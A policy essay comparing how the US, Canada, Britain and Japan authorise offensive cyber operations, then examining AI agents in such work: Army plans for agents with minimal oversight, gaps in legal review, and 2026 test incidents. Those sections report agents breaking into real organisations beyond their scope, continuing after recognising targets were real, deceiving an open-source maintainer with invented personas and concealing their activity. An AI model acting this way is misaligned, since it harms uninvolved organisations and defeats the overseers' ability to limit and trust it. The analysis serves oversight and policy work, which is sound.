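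Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, found that CSE's applications did not give ministers enough detail to understand the scope of what they were approving. The authorizations did not define the classes of activities, the techniques or the intended targets precisely enough. NSIRA recommended that CSE be more precise about all three, and about the reasons for its operations.

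NSIRA's findings are some of the best public evidence from any country on how precise mandates are, because its staff read the secret authorizations. They show that a detailed statute and a senior minister's signature do not guarantee a precise mandate. NSIRA also found that officials had no agreed threshold for telling a preemptive defensive operation from an active one. The label determines whether the foreign minister can refuse the operation.

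The government appears to have accepted in principle the recommendation on precision, but later authorizations are largely secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much changed. CSE also understandably wants broad classes, because they let it respond to a new threat without returning to the minister. With a broad class, however, CSE's staff rather than the minister decide what it includes.

If an important fact in the application changes, CSE's chief must tell the minister as soon as feasible. The minister can then withdraw or amend the authorization. This rule covers more kinds of unexpected change than the American examples do, but the act does not require CSE to stop in the meantime.

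### Britain: what the warrant has to show

Britain's National Cyber Force combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In a 2023 paper on how it works, the force committed to making its operations accountable, precise and calibrated. "Precise" refers to timing and targeting, and "calibrated" to a careful assessment of impact. These principles are sensible but too general for an operator to use in deciding whether to enter a particular server.

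Warrant law is more useful. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to hack equipment for information usually needs a warrant from a minister, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A targeted warrant must describe the type of equipment and the conduct it authorizes. It normally lasts six months, and the government must cancel it if the hacking is no longer necessary or proportionate. But the warrant also covers any other conduct needed to do what it expressly authorizes, which may include steps it doesn't describe.

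In 2021, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the High Court ruled on how specific a warrant must be under an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994. A warrant to interfere with property under section 5 must be specific enough to show officers whose property, or which property, they may interfere with, and may not leave the choice to their discretion. A warrant for "computers used by the following three people" would probably meet this test, while one for "computers used by anyone who threatens national security" would not.

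A warrant can cover many machines and still be precise if two officers reading it would pick the same ones. This is a better test of precision than the number of details in a document. The test would also suit the American packages, and under it a phrase like "the gang's infrastructure" would be too vague.

The rules are looser for acts abroad, where most offensive operations take place. Under section 7 of the 1994 act, a minister can authorize a particular act, a described kind of act, or whatever officers do in the course of a described operation. The minister must be satisfied that the likely consequences are reasonable, and the authorization lasts six months unless renewed. The High Court's ruling did not concern section 7, so an authorization for a whole operation can leave the choice of machines to the operators.

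### Japan: an outside body approves

Japan's "active cyber defense" legislation, passed in May 2025, lets specially designated police officers act against computers involved in a cyberattack, including computers abroad, when there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to people or property. They can take the steps needed to prevent the harm, such as deleting the attacker's software. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to do similar work against especially sophisticated and organized attacks from abroad on important systems.

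Under the law, a computer qualifies as a target if it is sending or receiving the harmful traffic, or storing the harmful data. Officers can therefore identify a target without establishing whether a gang or a government is behind the attack, which avoids the problem that the American presumption tries to solve. A computer can also qualify even if its owner has done nothing wrong, as when hackers have taken over a dentist's server.

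The Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission, an independent body, must normally approve a measure in advance. Officials must also consult the foreign minister if the measure targets a computer abroad. If there is no time for approval, officers can act first and notify the commission afterward. None of the other three systems requires approval from outside the executive for a disruptive operation abroad. An outside body may ask for more detail than an agency's own minister would, but the exception for urgent cases could weaken that scrutiny because the whole law is about urgent cases.

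Japan's law is narrower than the others because its purpose is to stop attacks. It would not authorize keeping covert access to a foreign railway for years in case of war. A narrow purpose makes a mandate more precise, even when its wording is general, because it limits which steps count as necessary.

### The six points compared

The table covers only what the public texts require. An individual package, authorization or warrant may go further.

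| Point | US memorandum | Canada | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Vetted companies, after two directors coordinate | CSE, with approval from one or two ministers | Intelligence agencies, with a minister's approval and sometimes a judicial commissioner's | Designated police or the military, normally with a commission's approval |
| Against whom | Foreign criminal groups, which officials presume are not state-run | Foreign people, states and groups, but no infrastructure in Canada | Specified property or equipment under a warrant; often a described operation abroad | Computers involved in a cyberattack |
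| With what effect | No likely death, serious injury or use of force | Proportionate; no intentional or criminally negligent bodily harm | Reasonable or proportionate | What is needed to prevent serious harm |
| By what method | Left to the procedures and each package | Classes of activity, which can be broad | Described conduct under a warrant; a described operation may be enough abroad | Necessary steps, such as deleting malware |
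| For how long | No limit on an operation | Up to one year | Usually six months, renewable | Tied to an urgent need |
| When to stop | When the company discovers that it has exceeded its limits | When the minister withdraws approval; CSE must report important changes | When the warrant is canceled or expires | When the need for action ends, by implication |

All four governments specify who may act and who approves. Canada and Britain also set fixed time limits, which are easy to apply. Rules about targets are harder to apply because all four texts describe a category, and someone has to decide whether a particular person or machine belongs to it. An operator can make that decision most easily under Japan's text.

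Limits on effects depend on a forecast, and words like "likely", "reasonable" and "proportionate" leave much of that forecast to judgment. All four countries' mandates specify methods least, except where a British warrant describes the conduct. The duty to stop is only as precise as the limits that the operator must not exceed.

Suppose an operator pursuing a ransomware gang can only continue by going through a rented server in Lyon. An American company would have to check its package for a limit on countries or routes. CSE would ask whether entering the server falls within an authorized class of activity, and a British officer would ask whether it belongs to the described operation. Japanese police could act on the server if it was relaying the attack, but would find it harder to justify entering it if it was merely a convenient way in. In each case, a person would have to decide after finding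 the server, using a text written without knowledge of it.

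## Which existing rules apply when an AI agent conducts the operation?

No public US rule deals specifically with AI agents that break into foreign networks. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, but more general rules still apply when an agent does the hacking: the law of armed conflict, the approval process for cyber operations, legal reviews of new weapons, and commanders' responsibility for their units. These rules assume that a person makes the important decisions. The US Army wants offensive agents that need little human oversight, though there is no public evidence that it has used one.

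### What the Army is building

According to Just Security, the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to rapidly adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption means acting against other people's systems, so the White House wants agents for offense as well as defense.

The most detailed public plan is ECHOTRIBBLE, a project of Army Cyber Command. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, describes the project from documents the command gave potential contractors. The Army wants agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" that can find targets and neutralize them, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely. The project focuses mainly on offensive missions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize"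 Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report, the agents would report back as little as possible and effectively destroy themselves when they finished.

Some of the project's records are public. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an example from the Army's slides in which an agent starts on one laptop, looks for nearby machines, and produces a separate copy for each type, from an Apple tablet to a Windows computer. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and on October 8 the Army and a nonprofit partner chose one, though they had not yet awarded a contract. The slides planned a prototype for about November 23, roughly six months after work was due to start, so that date has probably slipped unless the company began before it had a contract. In October it was unclear whether the project had produced any hacking tool, according to *Documents Reveal Military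 Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026), and nobody has publicly confirmed a delivery since.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Army plans to give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack. These would work much like a target list, but nothing comparable has become public for the path an agent takes to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that the agent may well hit its target, but asked "what path will it take?" He worried that it might go through an American water utility whose computers the adversary was using, and take the utility down too.

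The plan to report back as little as possible also matters for the mandate. The Army has a good military reason for it, since an intruder that transmits often is easier to detect. But a commander who receives no reports cannot tell an agent to stop, so meeting the duty to suspend an attack when the facts change depends on the agent itself. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions about safeguards.

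### What the command says about oversight

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, has described a much more cautious approach to the agents the command uses now. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people that builds agents for particular jobs, such as network analyst. The team trains the agents in an isolated test environment before letting them into the Army's own network, according to Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Eubank said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and that none had strayed.

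Eubank said in Ceder (2026), *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, that all of this work had a human in the loop in October. Teams of agents checked in with people every day, and a governance board decided whether an agent could do a given task unsupervised. In August he had stated the principle more broadly, saying in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that "humans are all responsible for risk".

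Other Army efforts are at different stages, and only some involve offense.

| Effort | Status in late 2026 | Planned or current oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the Army's own network | In use | People check and retrain them |
| AI that helps attack networks | In use, according to Eubank, who gave no details | A human in the loop |
| Project Griffin, defensive agents | The Army narrowed over 100 submissions to two companies | Agents respond with a human operator, perhaps later alone |
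| ECHOTRIBBLE, offensive agents | One bid chosen; contract and prototype not confirmed | "Minimal human oversight" |

Eubank's assurances are therefore mostly about agents in a network that the Army owns, where nobody has to ask which country a server is in or whether its owner consents. A clean record there is little evidence of how an agent would behave in a foreign network. The controls are also meant to be temporary. Eubank told the same audience that the command was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that the command had to "determine risk acceptance" for agents.

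The agents' speed will add to the pressure. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Someone who checked its work at the officer's pace would fall behind almost immediately, so the command must either check only a sample or give up much of the speed.

### The autonomous weapons directive leaves out cyberspace

Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's main policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The department issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

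The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which clearly include an AI agent that breaks into networks. Without this exclusion, the text would seem to cover hacking, because it applies to autonomous systems that use "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force".

Before the Army can formally develop a missile that chooses which enemy radar to hit, three senior officials must confirm that the design meets seven criteria concerning human judgment and the system's reliability, according to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), a report on an expert panel. The directive that requires this check does not require it for an AI agent that chooses which radar's control server to wipe, although both weapons might disable the same radar.

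The exclusion has a plausible justification. Offensive cyber operations already needed a separate and demanding approval when the department first issued the directive, shortly after the White House issued PPD-20. But that kind of approval is mainly about an operation's target and likely effects. An official could judge both well without learning how often the agent leaves the network it is supposed to stay in, which is the kind of question the reliability check would have covered.

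The autonomous weapons directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI (Freedberg 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*), including an update of the directive (Constantin 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the department finished the update, and the 2023 edition appears to be the latest public one.

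A revision could cover cyber agents, continue to exclude them, or relax the rules for every autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update and points to the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. Deleting the exclusion would make that problem worse, because software that blocks a suspicious address on the Army's own network is also autonomous. The department could avoid this by covering only agents that can cause effects in networks it does not own.

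### Which duties remain?

The exclusion removes one layer of review but gives agents no legal privileges. A cyber operation still needs approval, and in an armed conflict the rules on attacks and precautions still bind the forces that use the agent. The panel described by the Lieber Institute thought AI might be irrelevant to whether an operation counts as an attack, since that depends on the operation's consequences.

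AI makes more difference to the duties that depend on foresight. Commanders must estimate civilian harm in good faith, and the panel concluded that commanders who let an AI system do part of that work need to be confident in the information it uses. An enemy could corrupt that information, for example by labeling a hospital's server as an ammunition database in the hope that an American agent would attack it and cause a scandal. The same trick could fool a human operator, but it might fool many copies of one agent at once.

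### What do lawyers review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The rule is meant to make a government consider legality before it adopts a weapon, and other states do not have to accept its conclusion. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Defense Department policy requires a legal review of weapons, including cyber weapons. Army rules extend this requirement to the development, procurement and fielding of weapons.

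Some agents could escape legal review because of how officials classify them. The department's law of war manual notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon, and the Lieber Institute infers that the others may not get the same legal review. ECHOTRIBBLE would presumably count as a weapon, since its purpose is to neutralize targets. A general-purpose agent that the Army buys to map networks is harder to classify. If an operator later gives it permission to delete files, it becomes capable of an attack without anyone buying a new product.

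Reviewers also have more difficulty deciding what to examine in an AI agent than in a bomb. They can ask what a bomb does when it works as designed, but an agent's behavior depends on its underlying model, the tools it can use, its instructions and whatever it finds in the network. A legal review of the model alone therefore covers only part of the weapon.

Reviewing an agent's instructions is a particularly unreliable safeguard, because the agent may not retain them. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) gives an example from office work. In February 2026, a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, without acting on its own. The software compressed its record of the conversation to save space, and the restriction was lost. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop, until the user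 physically ended the process. A lawyer reviewing the original instructions would have found nothing wrong with them.

Saito and colleagues propose a measure called goal-specification granularity, which describes how much of the decision-making a person has fixed by the time the agent starts. The instruction "Disable this account on this server, using this login" fixes nearly everything, while "Stop this unit from communicating" leaves the agent to choose the targets, the methods and the path. They found that existing technical tools for AI governance do not record this property. Legal reviewers could approve an agent only for instructions above a certain level of detail, much as an engineer might certify a bomb for use only with a particular fuze.

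### When does a changed agent need another review?

The Defense Department's directive requires a legal review both when the department buys an autonomous weapon and when it modifies one. The directive excludes cyber agents, so this requirement does not apply to them, even though they change far more often than missiles. Army Cyber Command, for example, retrains its agents and widens their permissions as they improve.

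No public US rule sets out which changes to a cyber agent require a new legal review. A cautious lawyer might draw the lines like this:

| Change | Likely effect on behavior | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A new target of a familiar type | Small | Review the operation as usual |
| Rewritten instructions | Possibly large | Repeat the tests; get a new legal review if the limits are looser |
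| A new tool, such as one for self-copying | The agent can cause new effects | New tests and legal review |
| A new underlying model | Hard to predict | New tests and legal review |
| Removal of a human approval step | Mistakes can go further before anyone notices | New legal review |

The last row is easy to overlook because the software may stay the same. But if the first review relied on a person approving each deletion, its conclusion no longer holds once that approval is removed. The command's governance board decides when agents may work unsupervised, so it would be a natural place to trigger a new review. Whether lawyers sit on the board is not public.

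The Lieber Institute's panel agreed that states should not outsource their legal duties to each other, so an ally that uses an American agent must check that doing so meets its own obligations. The same agent might be lawful for one government and not for another, because governments disagree about whether disabling a system is an attack. An ally that buys an agent that has passed an American review would therefore save less work than it might expect.

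### Who answers for an unapproved act?

Suppose a US unit sends an AI agent to disable an enemy command server. On the way, the agent breaks into a water utility in a neutral country and shuts down its pumps. Nobody requested or approved this.

The United States would be responsible to the neutral country for the agent's acts. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Gary Corn made a similar point about private companies that hack for the government. An AI agent has no legal personality, so its acts count as acts of the unit that used it.

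This establishes who acted, but not whether the act was illegal. If careful planners had no reason to foresee the damage to the pumps, the attack on the command server may still have been proportionate. The neutral country would have a better claim under the law of neutrality or, in the view of many governments, for a violation of its sovereignty.

Commanders can face criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their subordinates would break the law of war and failed to act. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control his troops. This rule is awkward to apply to an AI agent because it concerns other people's crimes, and software cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would probably have to show that launching the agent was itself criminal, for instance because the commander knew it tended to attack the wrong systems.

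The Army can discipline a commander without proving a crime. Its regulations hold commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". The Lieber Institute's panel added that commanders who use AI must stay reasonably aware of what it is doing and watch for signs that it is behaving in unintended ways. That is hard to do with an agent that hardly ever reports back. Choosing a weapon that nobody can supervise could itself be the commander's failure, though the commander might argue that the lack of reports made supervision impossible.

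The operator who launched the agent is harder to blame. If the instructions were lawful and the operator followed procedure, the operator may have had no wrongful intent and no way to intervene.

Developers have few direct duties under existing rules. The panel noted that private companies are not obliged to ensure that armed forces follow the law of war, and suggested that the government could add such an obligation to its contracting standards. Constantin reported that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, which may also reduce developers' control. If a company discovered a dangerous fault after delivery, it could warn the military but could not switch the model off on its own. This strengthens the case for holding the government responsible from then on.

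### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some scholars worry that autonomous systems will cause harm for which no person is properly responsible. Saito and colleagues find a version of this problem in the rules on civilians who take part in war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they participate directly in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it causes harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm.

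A volunteer hacker who has a chatbot write an attack program and then runs it clearly meets this test, as does one who approves each step an agent proposes. But Saito and colleagues argue that a hacker who only gives an autonomous system a goal does not, because the system makes the decisions that cause the harm. The guidance would treat that hacker more like a weapons manufacturer than a fighter. Delegating more of the attack would therefore make someone less of a participant, which can hardly be the rule's purpose.

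One objection is that someone who lays a mine participates directly in hostilities, even though the mine explodes after they have left. Saito and colleagues reply that the minelayer has built the decision into the device beforehand, whereas the agent makes new decisions. This reply is convincing if the hacker's instruction was "hurt the enemy's logistics". It is weaker if the hacker named the server and the effect and let the agent choose only the method. Their argument is about which civilians may be attacked, not who is guilty, so it does not show that a state's forces would escape responsibility. It could matter for contractors who used agents in a war.

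By contrast, the Lieber Institute's panel saw a difference "in degree" and concluded that AI makes existing obligations more complex without necessarily changing how the law applies. Machines cannot bear legal liability, so the people who use them must think earlier and harder about what happens when the machines make mistakes. Eubank's statement that humans are responsible for all risk fits this view.

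The panel is right about states, which answer for their forces whether a soldier or a program acts. There is a gap in individual responsibility, but it is not entirely new. Courts have always had trouble punishing anyone for harm that nobody intended or foresaw, as when a missile malfunctions. AI agents make such cases more likely because they make many more decisions that no person has considered.

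The gap should shrink as evidence accumulates. After the incidents of 2026, a commander can hardly claim to have been unable to imagine an agent leaving its approved limits. Officials could narrow the gap further if each mandate named the person who accepts the risk of the path the agent takes, and recorded what that person knew about how the agent behaved in tests.

### Authority written for people

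Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that rules of engagement, operational authorities and oversight requirements all assume human agency and need to be re-examined. They add that recent executive orders on AI and cybersecurity did not create new authorities for using AI in cyber operations. As Army researchers, they are well placed to notice such a gap, although a classified policy might fill some of it.

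Dotterrer and colleagues do not think a person must always approve each step, because agents do not get tired or frightened and might follow the law better than people under stress. They also argue that policymakers need experience with agents to write good rules, but units will hesitate to use agents they do not trust, and without good rules they have less reason to trust them. They want domestic standards to come first and suggest the European Union's AI law as one starting point, which is an odd choice because that law exempts military systems.

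For offensive operations, they recommend that people direct agents and make up for their weaknesses, chiefly that agents can't sustain a long operation. That assessment is out of date, which undermines part of the recommendation. If agents no longer need people to complete an intrusion, units will keep people involved only when a rule requires it or a commander insists.

Just Security proposes such a rule for the most capable agents. High-risk offensive operations would need executive-level authorization and a documented risk assessment, much as covert action already needs approval at the highest level. This would record a named official's judgment before launch. But someone would have to define "high-risk", and a definition based only on the target would miss the water utility case, where the danger came from the route.

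## What have AI agents done when given a limited hacking task?

In tests during 2026, some AI agents told to break into simulated networks attacked real organizations. In some cases nobody had written down the limit the agents crossed, and in others the instructions contained false information. Some agents recognized that they were out of bounds and continued anyway. Most test runs had no such problems. There is no comparable public evidence from state operations.

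The remedy depends on which of these went wrong. A drafter can add a missing limit or correct a false statement, but clearer wording will do little to restrain an agent that already understands the limit. Several of the incidents had more than one cause.

These cases all began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The organizers set the goal and largely leave the method open. Mandates for cyber operations are often similar in that they specify a target and leave the intrusion path to the operator.

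### When nobody wrote the limit

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran seven models on two simulated networks in late July 2026. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

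| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. This rate doesn't reliably predict how often it would do so again, because the runs influenced each other. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and public messages it left behind.

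In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, using several invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent seems to have chosen the project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the exercise. The method it used was also forbidden.

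AISI had not told the agents to leave other people's systems alone when they used the internet, or to avoid deceiving real people. It explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. A human tester probably would not have needed them either. Someone writing a military order could easily make the same assumption and leave out instructions that seem too obvious to mention.

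According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not explain how the agents could use the internet, so they did not simply disobey it. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and put attack material on a publicly accessible server. None of this worked. AISI considered these actions unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real services outside the simulated network.

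OpenAI did not say that either action broke an express term of the prompt. Whether the actions were allowed depends on how to treat actions the prompt did not mention. Under restrictive rules like those in the Sanremo handbook, both were forbidden because nothing permitted them. Under permissive rules, opening an account with an outside company might have been acceptable unless the list of exclusions covered it. The prompt apparently did not tell the agents which kind of rules applied.

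A source told Axios that the organizations involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If the people who set a test disagree about its limits, an agent cannot work those limits out from the prompt.

The security writer Bruce Schneier calls conduct like this "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The name suits an agent that uses a method nobody thought to exclude, but it suits Mythos 5 less well, because that agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code.

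### When the instructions were false

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, across three separate incidents.

According to the prompt, the agents were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The prompt set no limit on where the agents could look for the flag.

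Falsely telling the agent that it had no internet access was probably worse than telling it nothing. An agent that knows nothing about its connection might wonder whether a website is real, but one that has been told it is offline has good reason to think that every website it finds is part of the exercise. The website's appearance doesn't help much, because test designers try to make simulated targets look realistic.

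Each incident involved a different model, and the three responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Once the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used one company's credentials to get further into its systems | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was not |
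| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. After having trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked it instead. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

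Mythos 5 came closer to the right answer. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged them. The date was correct, but a model's training data ends before its release, so it can mistake the real date for a made-up one. An agent on a long military operation could make the same mistake about any fact that had changed since its training.

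The software was publicly available for about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that routinely checks new software for malware. Mythos 5 had no information that this company existed. No target list would have included the company, and a review of only the intended target would have missed it.

The research model stopped after it found that the system it had entered was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. A stop condition is meant to produce this behavior, but the model had already broken in. A duty to stop on finding a real system therefore protects organizations the model might enter next more than the one it has already entered.

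Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. That caution is justified, because the research model was run once and the evidence it found may have been harder to explain away.

Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thinks a prompt specifying which systems Claude could and could not attack would probably have kept it off the internet. This is quite plausible for the research model, which stopped once it understood where it was, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognizing a real company.

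AISI's tests also give reason to doubt that a clear scope would have worked in Anthropic's tests. AISI's prompt named systems inside and outside the scope, and some agents still went outside it. But AISI deliberately provided internet access, while Anthropic meant to rule it out, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in another test run by Irregular. The prompt again said there was no internet access, the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. The problem is therefore not limited to Claude, and a name alone is a poor way to identify a target.

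In a number of AISI's runs, false instructions in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. The false instructions explain only part of the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

In their reviews, Anthropic found one bad run in about 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. Anthropic's figure probably understates the risk because it counts every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of those environments were presumably sealed as intended. Every agent in AISI's tests had a working connection. AISI's figure is therefore closer to the rate that matters for a mandate, which is how often agents cross a line when nothing physically stops them, although it comes from far fewer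 runs.

### When the agent understood the limit

In the clearest case, agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluation group METR, found that the agents often recognized that the attack was out of scope, but that ethical concerns only rarely limited what they did. This finding comes from automated scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is good evidence that some agents knew the attack was out of scope, but weaker evidence of how many did.

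The other incidents are harder to classify. Opus 4.7 understood that the company was real, but its instructions had not put real companies off limits. In two runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, so it may have misread its task rather than defied it. In the other two, it recognized that the system was real and continued without deciding that it was part of the exercise. A careful person would have stopped in all four runs, because an exercise that supposedly has no internet access should not lead to a real company's customer data or passwords.

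Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI tests looks more like knowing defiance, because the agent concealed what it was doing, as people usually do when they expect others to object. When a member of the public warned that the agent's code contained malware, the agent denied it and then used a second invented person to vouch for the code, timing that message to seem independent.

But the agent may have thought that the people it was deceiving were part of the simulation, in which case fooling a maintainer could have seemed like a legitimate move in the exercise. AISI says that its evidence is mixed and that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. The maintainer was deceived either way, but the difference matters to someone drafting a mandate, because truthfully telling the agent that the targets were real might have changed its behavior if it thought they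 were simulated, but not if it already knew they were real.

### A general rule, tested on coding agents

Incidents like these are hard to learn from because they differ in so many ways. *Invitations to Search* (Mouzouni, 2026) kept nearly everything the same and changed one sentence at a time.

The agents had to solve short programming problems in sealed environments, each containing a planted file that made the test program report success whatever the agent had written. Every prompt included the rule "Always respect all rules and access policies" and a role, usually that of a software engineer. Every prompt except the baseline also had one sentence that varied. Mouzouni flagged a trial if the agent issued a command containing a word that normally identified the planted file.

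The main experiment tested 36 sentences on four models. Of 7,400 attempted trials, 4,968 produced valid results, and technical errors invalidated the rest. Only two of the 144 comparisons remained statistically significant after Mouzouni corrected for the number of tests. Both involved Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The table combines the main experiment with repeat runs on that model.

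| Wording in the prompt | Flagged trials, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 0 of 150 |
| "There may be hidden clues in the environment" | 59 of 150 (39%) |
| "Find the flag to win" | 51 of 150 (34%) |
| "Always check for hidden files and directories" | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| "Use every advantage available" | 5 of 100 (5%) |

Telling the agent it had administrator access, promising it a bonus or threatening to fire it had no detectable effect, although the experiment could easily have missed a true rate of up to about 15 percent. Three other models tried to access the file in 9 to 13 percent of trials when the prompt told them to find a flag. GPT-4.1 never did so in 2,250 trials, and Mouzouni could not tell whether that reflected caution or a lack of ability.

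The first version of the study, from April, was presented as 10,000 trials on what makes agents exploit weaknesses. The November revision makes the narrower claim that the experiment detects when agents access the planted file but cannot show whether they relied on it to pass. Mouzouni examined 25 recorded trials from a separate run. In the two that met the study's criterion, the agent wrote a correct program and openly reported the file.

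Mouzouni offers two explanations. An agent that has to find hidden things may treat the search as its task and stop applying the rule. Or there may have been no conflict, because nothing in the environment made the file off limits. The second explanation seems better because both agents disclosed what they had found. "Respect all rules" gives an agent very little guidance if no specific rule covers its situation. Similarly, an operator ordered to comply with international law still has to work out what the law requires on an unfamiliar server.

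A general rule may still be useful. In earlier trials without the rule, the agent reached the file in 24 of 30 trials when a permissive prompt encouraged it to "think outside the box." When the prompt included the rule and kept only that phrase from the permissive prompt, the agent reached the file in 3 of 50 trials. The rule may have contributed to the drop, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

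Anthropic and AISI both told their agents to find a flag. That wording may have made the agents more willing to explore, but Mouzouni's evidence for this comes from older models, which faced a much smaller temptation than the open internet.

### Damage inside the approved target

An agent can also do harm without leaving its target. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project by Ho, tested this. Four small models each spent up to 30 minutes attacking a simulated business website and a simulated water treatment plant. Written rules of engagement gave them one machine to test and allowed them to use every service on it. Ho compared the weaknesses the models found with the harm they did.

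"Availability" in the table is the share of automatic checks in which the system was working normally. For the water plant, the checks also tested whether chemical levels were safe.

| Model | Website: weaknesses found | Website: exposures of sensitive records | Website: availability | Water plant: weaknesses found | Water plant: availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 21,619 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 100% |
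| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 4,659 | 65% | 8 of 10 | 17% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 of 11 | 0 | 100% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 11 | 0 | 100% | 1 of 10 | 100% |

The two models that found the most on the website were also the only ones that exposed sensitive records. Claude Haiku found by far the most at the water plant, where it made one unsafe change and the plant failed most of its checks. Gemini and Qwen caused no recorded harm, but they found almost nothing. An agent that makes little progress has few chances to cause harm, so the absence of recorded harm is reassuring only if the agent can also do the task.

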